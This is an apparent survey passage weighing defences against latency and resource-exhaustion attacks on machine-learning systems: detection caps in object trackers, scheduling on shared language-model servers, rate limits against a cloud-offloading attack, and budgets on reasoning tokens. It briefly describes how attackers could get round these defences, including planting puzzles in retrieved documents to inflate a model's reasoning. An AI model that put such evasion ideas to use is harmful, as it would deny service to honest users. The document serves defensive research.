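With RT-DETR, the cap of 10 restored nearly normal speed but discarded more than half the detections. That seems too much to lose, because the attack had added only 8 per cent to the total time. The researchers tested the caps only at the attack's small perturbation budget, at which this tracker misses no deadlines anyway. A cap might be worth the lost detections at the large budget. They also counted detections without checking whether they were correct, so some of those discarded may have been wrong.

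The regional cap showed no clear advantage. For RT-DETR, it let through fewer clean detections than the cap of 10 and left a slightly larger slowdown, though differences this small may be noise.

Like the detector's own limit on boxes, a cap on each frame doesn't stop false tracks from building up over time. Even with a cap of 10, an attacker could create about 300 false tracks. An attacker who knows the cap could also try to give phantoms higher confidence scores than the real objects, so that phantoms take every place under the cap. The researchers did not test such an attack.

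### Limits on a shared service

On a server shared by many users, the defence in *PD^3F* (2025) groups requests by estimated resource use, schedules them accordingly and ends excessive output early. In tests on six open models, performance on ordinary traffic stayed stable.

The paper reports that its index identified hostile prompts without flagging any legitimate ones. That result depends on how much computation the legitimate requests needed. The defence also relies on recognising requests that need a lot of computation, so it needs testing against an attacker who tries to make them look as if they need little.

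Gu and colleagues propose a defence called Bounded Escalation for GateDrain, the attack that sends easy images to an expensive cloud model. It controls access to the cloud in several ways:

- Each source has an allowance of five cloud requests, which refills at 0.69 per second.
- Unauthenticated users can't use the last 32 of the queue's 64 places.
- Authenticated users, meaning those with a verified account, go first.
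- An optional global limit gives all unauthenticated users a shared allowance of 20 requests, which refills at 14.95 per second.

If the defence refuses a request, the device uses the answer its small model has already produced.

A limit on each source fails when the attacker can create many sources. Each source can send at most about 46 requests in one minute (5 + 0.69 × 60), so 250 false identities can send 11,600. The global limit caps all unauthenticated users at a combined total of about 917.

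The researchers simulated an attack with 250 identities. The table shows 99th-percentile latency for honest requests that reached the cloud, and the share of honest unauthenticated requests that the system refused.

| Policy | Latency, authenticated users (ms) | Latency, all honest users (ms) | Honest unauthenticated requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8 |
| Limit on each source | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8 |
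| Reserved places | 886 | 878 | 1.9 |
| Priority for authenticated users | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8 |
| All three | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8 |
| All three and the global limit | 72 | 85 | 52.1 |

Priority alone protected authenticated users but made everyone else wait much longer. Only the global limit restored low latency for both groups, by refusing more than half of the honest unauthenticated requests. Estimated accuracy for honest users fell from 89.7 per cent without a defence to 85.5 per cent, because more of them received the small model's answer.

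Honest unauthenticated users sent about 6 cloud requests per second and the attacker sent 25. The limit admitted about 15 of those 31 without distinguishing between the two groups, so it refused about 52 per cent of each group's requests. If the attacker sent 50 requests per second, the same limit would refuse about 73 per cent. The attacker can no longer cause long queues but can still deny honest users the better model.

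In a second set of simulations, a global limit alone did nearly as well as the full defence. Honest users' latency was 94 milliseconds with the global limit alone and 87 with the full defence, and both policies refused about 52 per cent of honest unauthenticated requests. The full defence's other measures matter when an operator sets the global limit too high. At 32 requests per second, authenticated users waited 1,623 milliseconds with the global limit alone and 76 with the full defence.

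The researchers also tried to exploit the rules with up to 2,500 identities, rates close to each source's limit, and bursts of traffic. Latency for authenticated users stayed below 90 milliseconds. This is stronger evidence than most defences have, although the attacker did not adjust the images, identities and timing together.

### Who found that limits work

The survey by Zonghua Gu and colleagues recommends limiting the work that enters each computationally heavy stage. It describes TrackShield as the first direct evidence that an admission cap limits a stage's work under a published latency attack. The recommendation and its main evidence are not independent, because Gu is the first author of both papers. Gu is also the first author of TrackFlood and GateDrain, and Amin Saremi co-wrote the survey and TrackFlood.

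The overlap doesn't make the measurements wrong, and these papers report the drawbacks of their own defences in detail. The arithmetic behind an admission cap also doesn't depend on who tests it. Independent tests are needed to measure how much a useful cap reduces accuracy and service.

### Objections to hard limits

One objection is that limits do the most harm to difficult but legitimate inputs, such as a crowded junction or a hard maths question. Operators can reduce this harm by setting different limits for different jobs. A shop's support assistant rarely needs as high a reasoning limit as a maths tutor, and an application could allow less reasoning when it has retrieved text from an untrusted page. It could also let users ask for more reasoning after a response reaches the limit.

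A vehicle can't pause for more computing time, so the choice of which objects to keep matters more. The caps described here mostly keep the highest-confidence detections or the oldest tracks. A cap could favour objects near the vehicle's path instead, but an attacker might then place phantoms there.

Another objection is that a system can miss its deadline even when every stage stays within its own limit. Suppose a pipeline has a deadline of 50 milliseconds and five stages that normally take 8 milliseconds each. If each stage is allowed 12 milliseconds, an attacker can make the pipeline take 60 without exceeding any stage's limit. The engineer can prevent this by dividing the deadline among the stages, which allows each one 10 milliseconds. This works only if every stage has a limit and the engineer knows the longest time the permitted work can take. TrackShield's appearance network shows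 how much delay one unlimited stage can add.

Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to contain a hostile workload across a whole system, from input to final outcome. A limit on the total is easier to enforce for a language-model agent, because token counts from separate calls can be added together. Twenty calls with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response could produce 160,000 tokens, so the operator could also set a limit of 30,000 for the whole task. That limit would need to count work by other models that the agent calls.

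Limits also turn delays into missing answers. On a shared server this can still be an improvement, because ending one long response frees memory for other users. But when the attacker has planted a puzzle in a document, an innocent user loses the answer. The operator could instead end the reasoning at 6,000 tokens and keep 2,000 for the answer. That might work well for simple factual questions, which the model can answer with little of its reasoning, but less well for questions that need most of it.

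An attacker may also want the system to give no answer. The survey gives the example of software that withholds a model's prediction unless it can prove the prediction is robust. An attacker who repeatedly causes it to withhold predictions denies people the service without having to slow it down.
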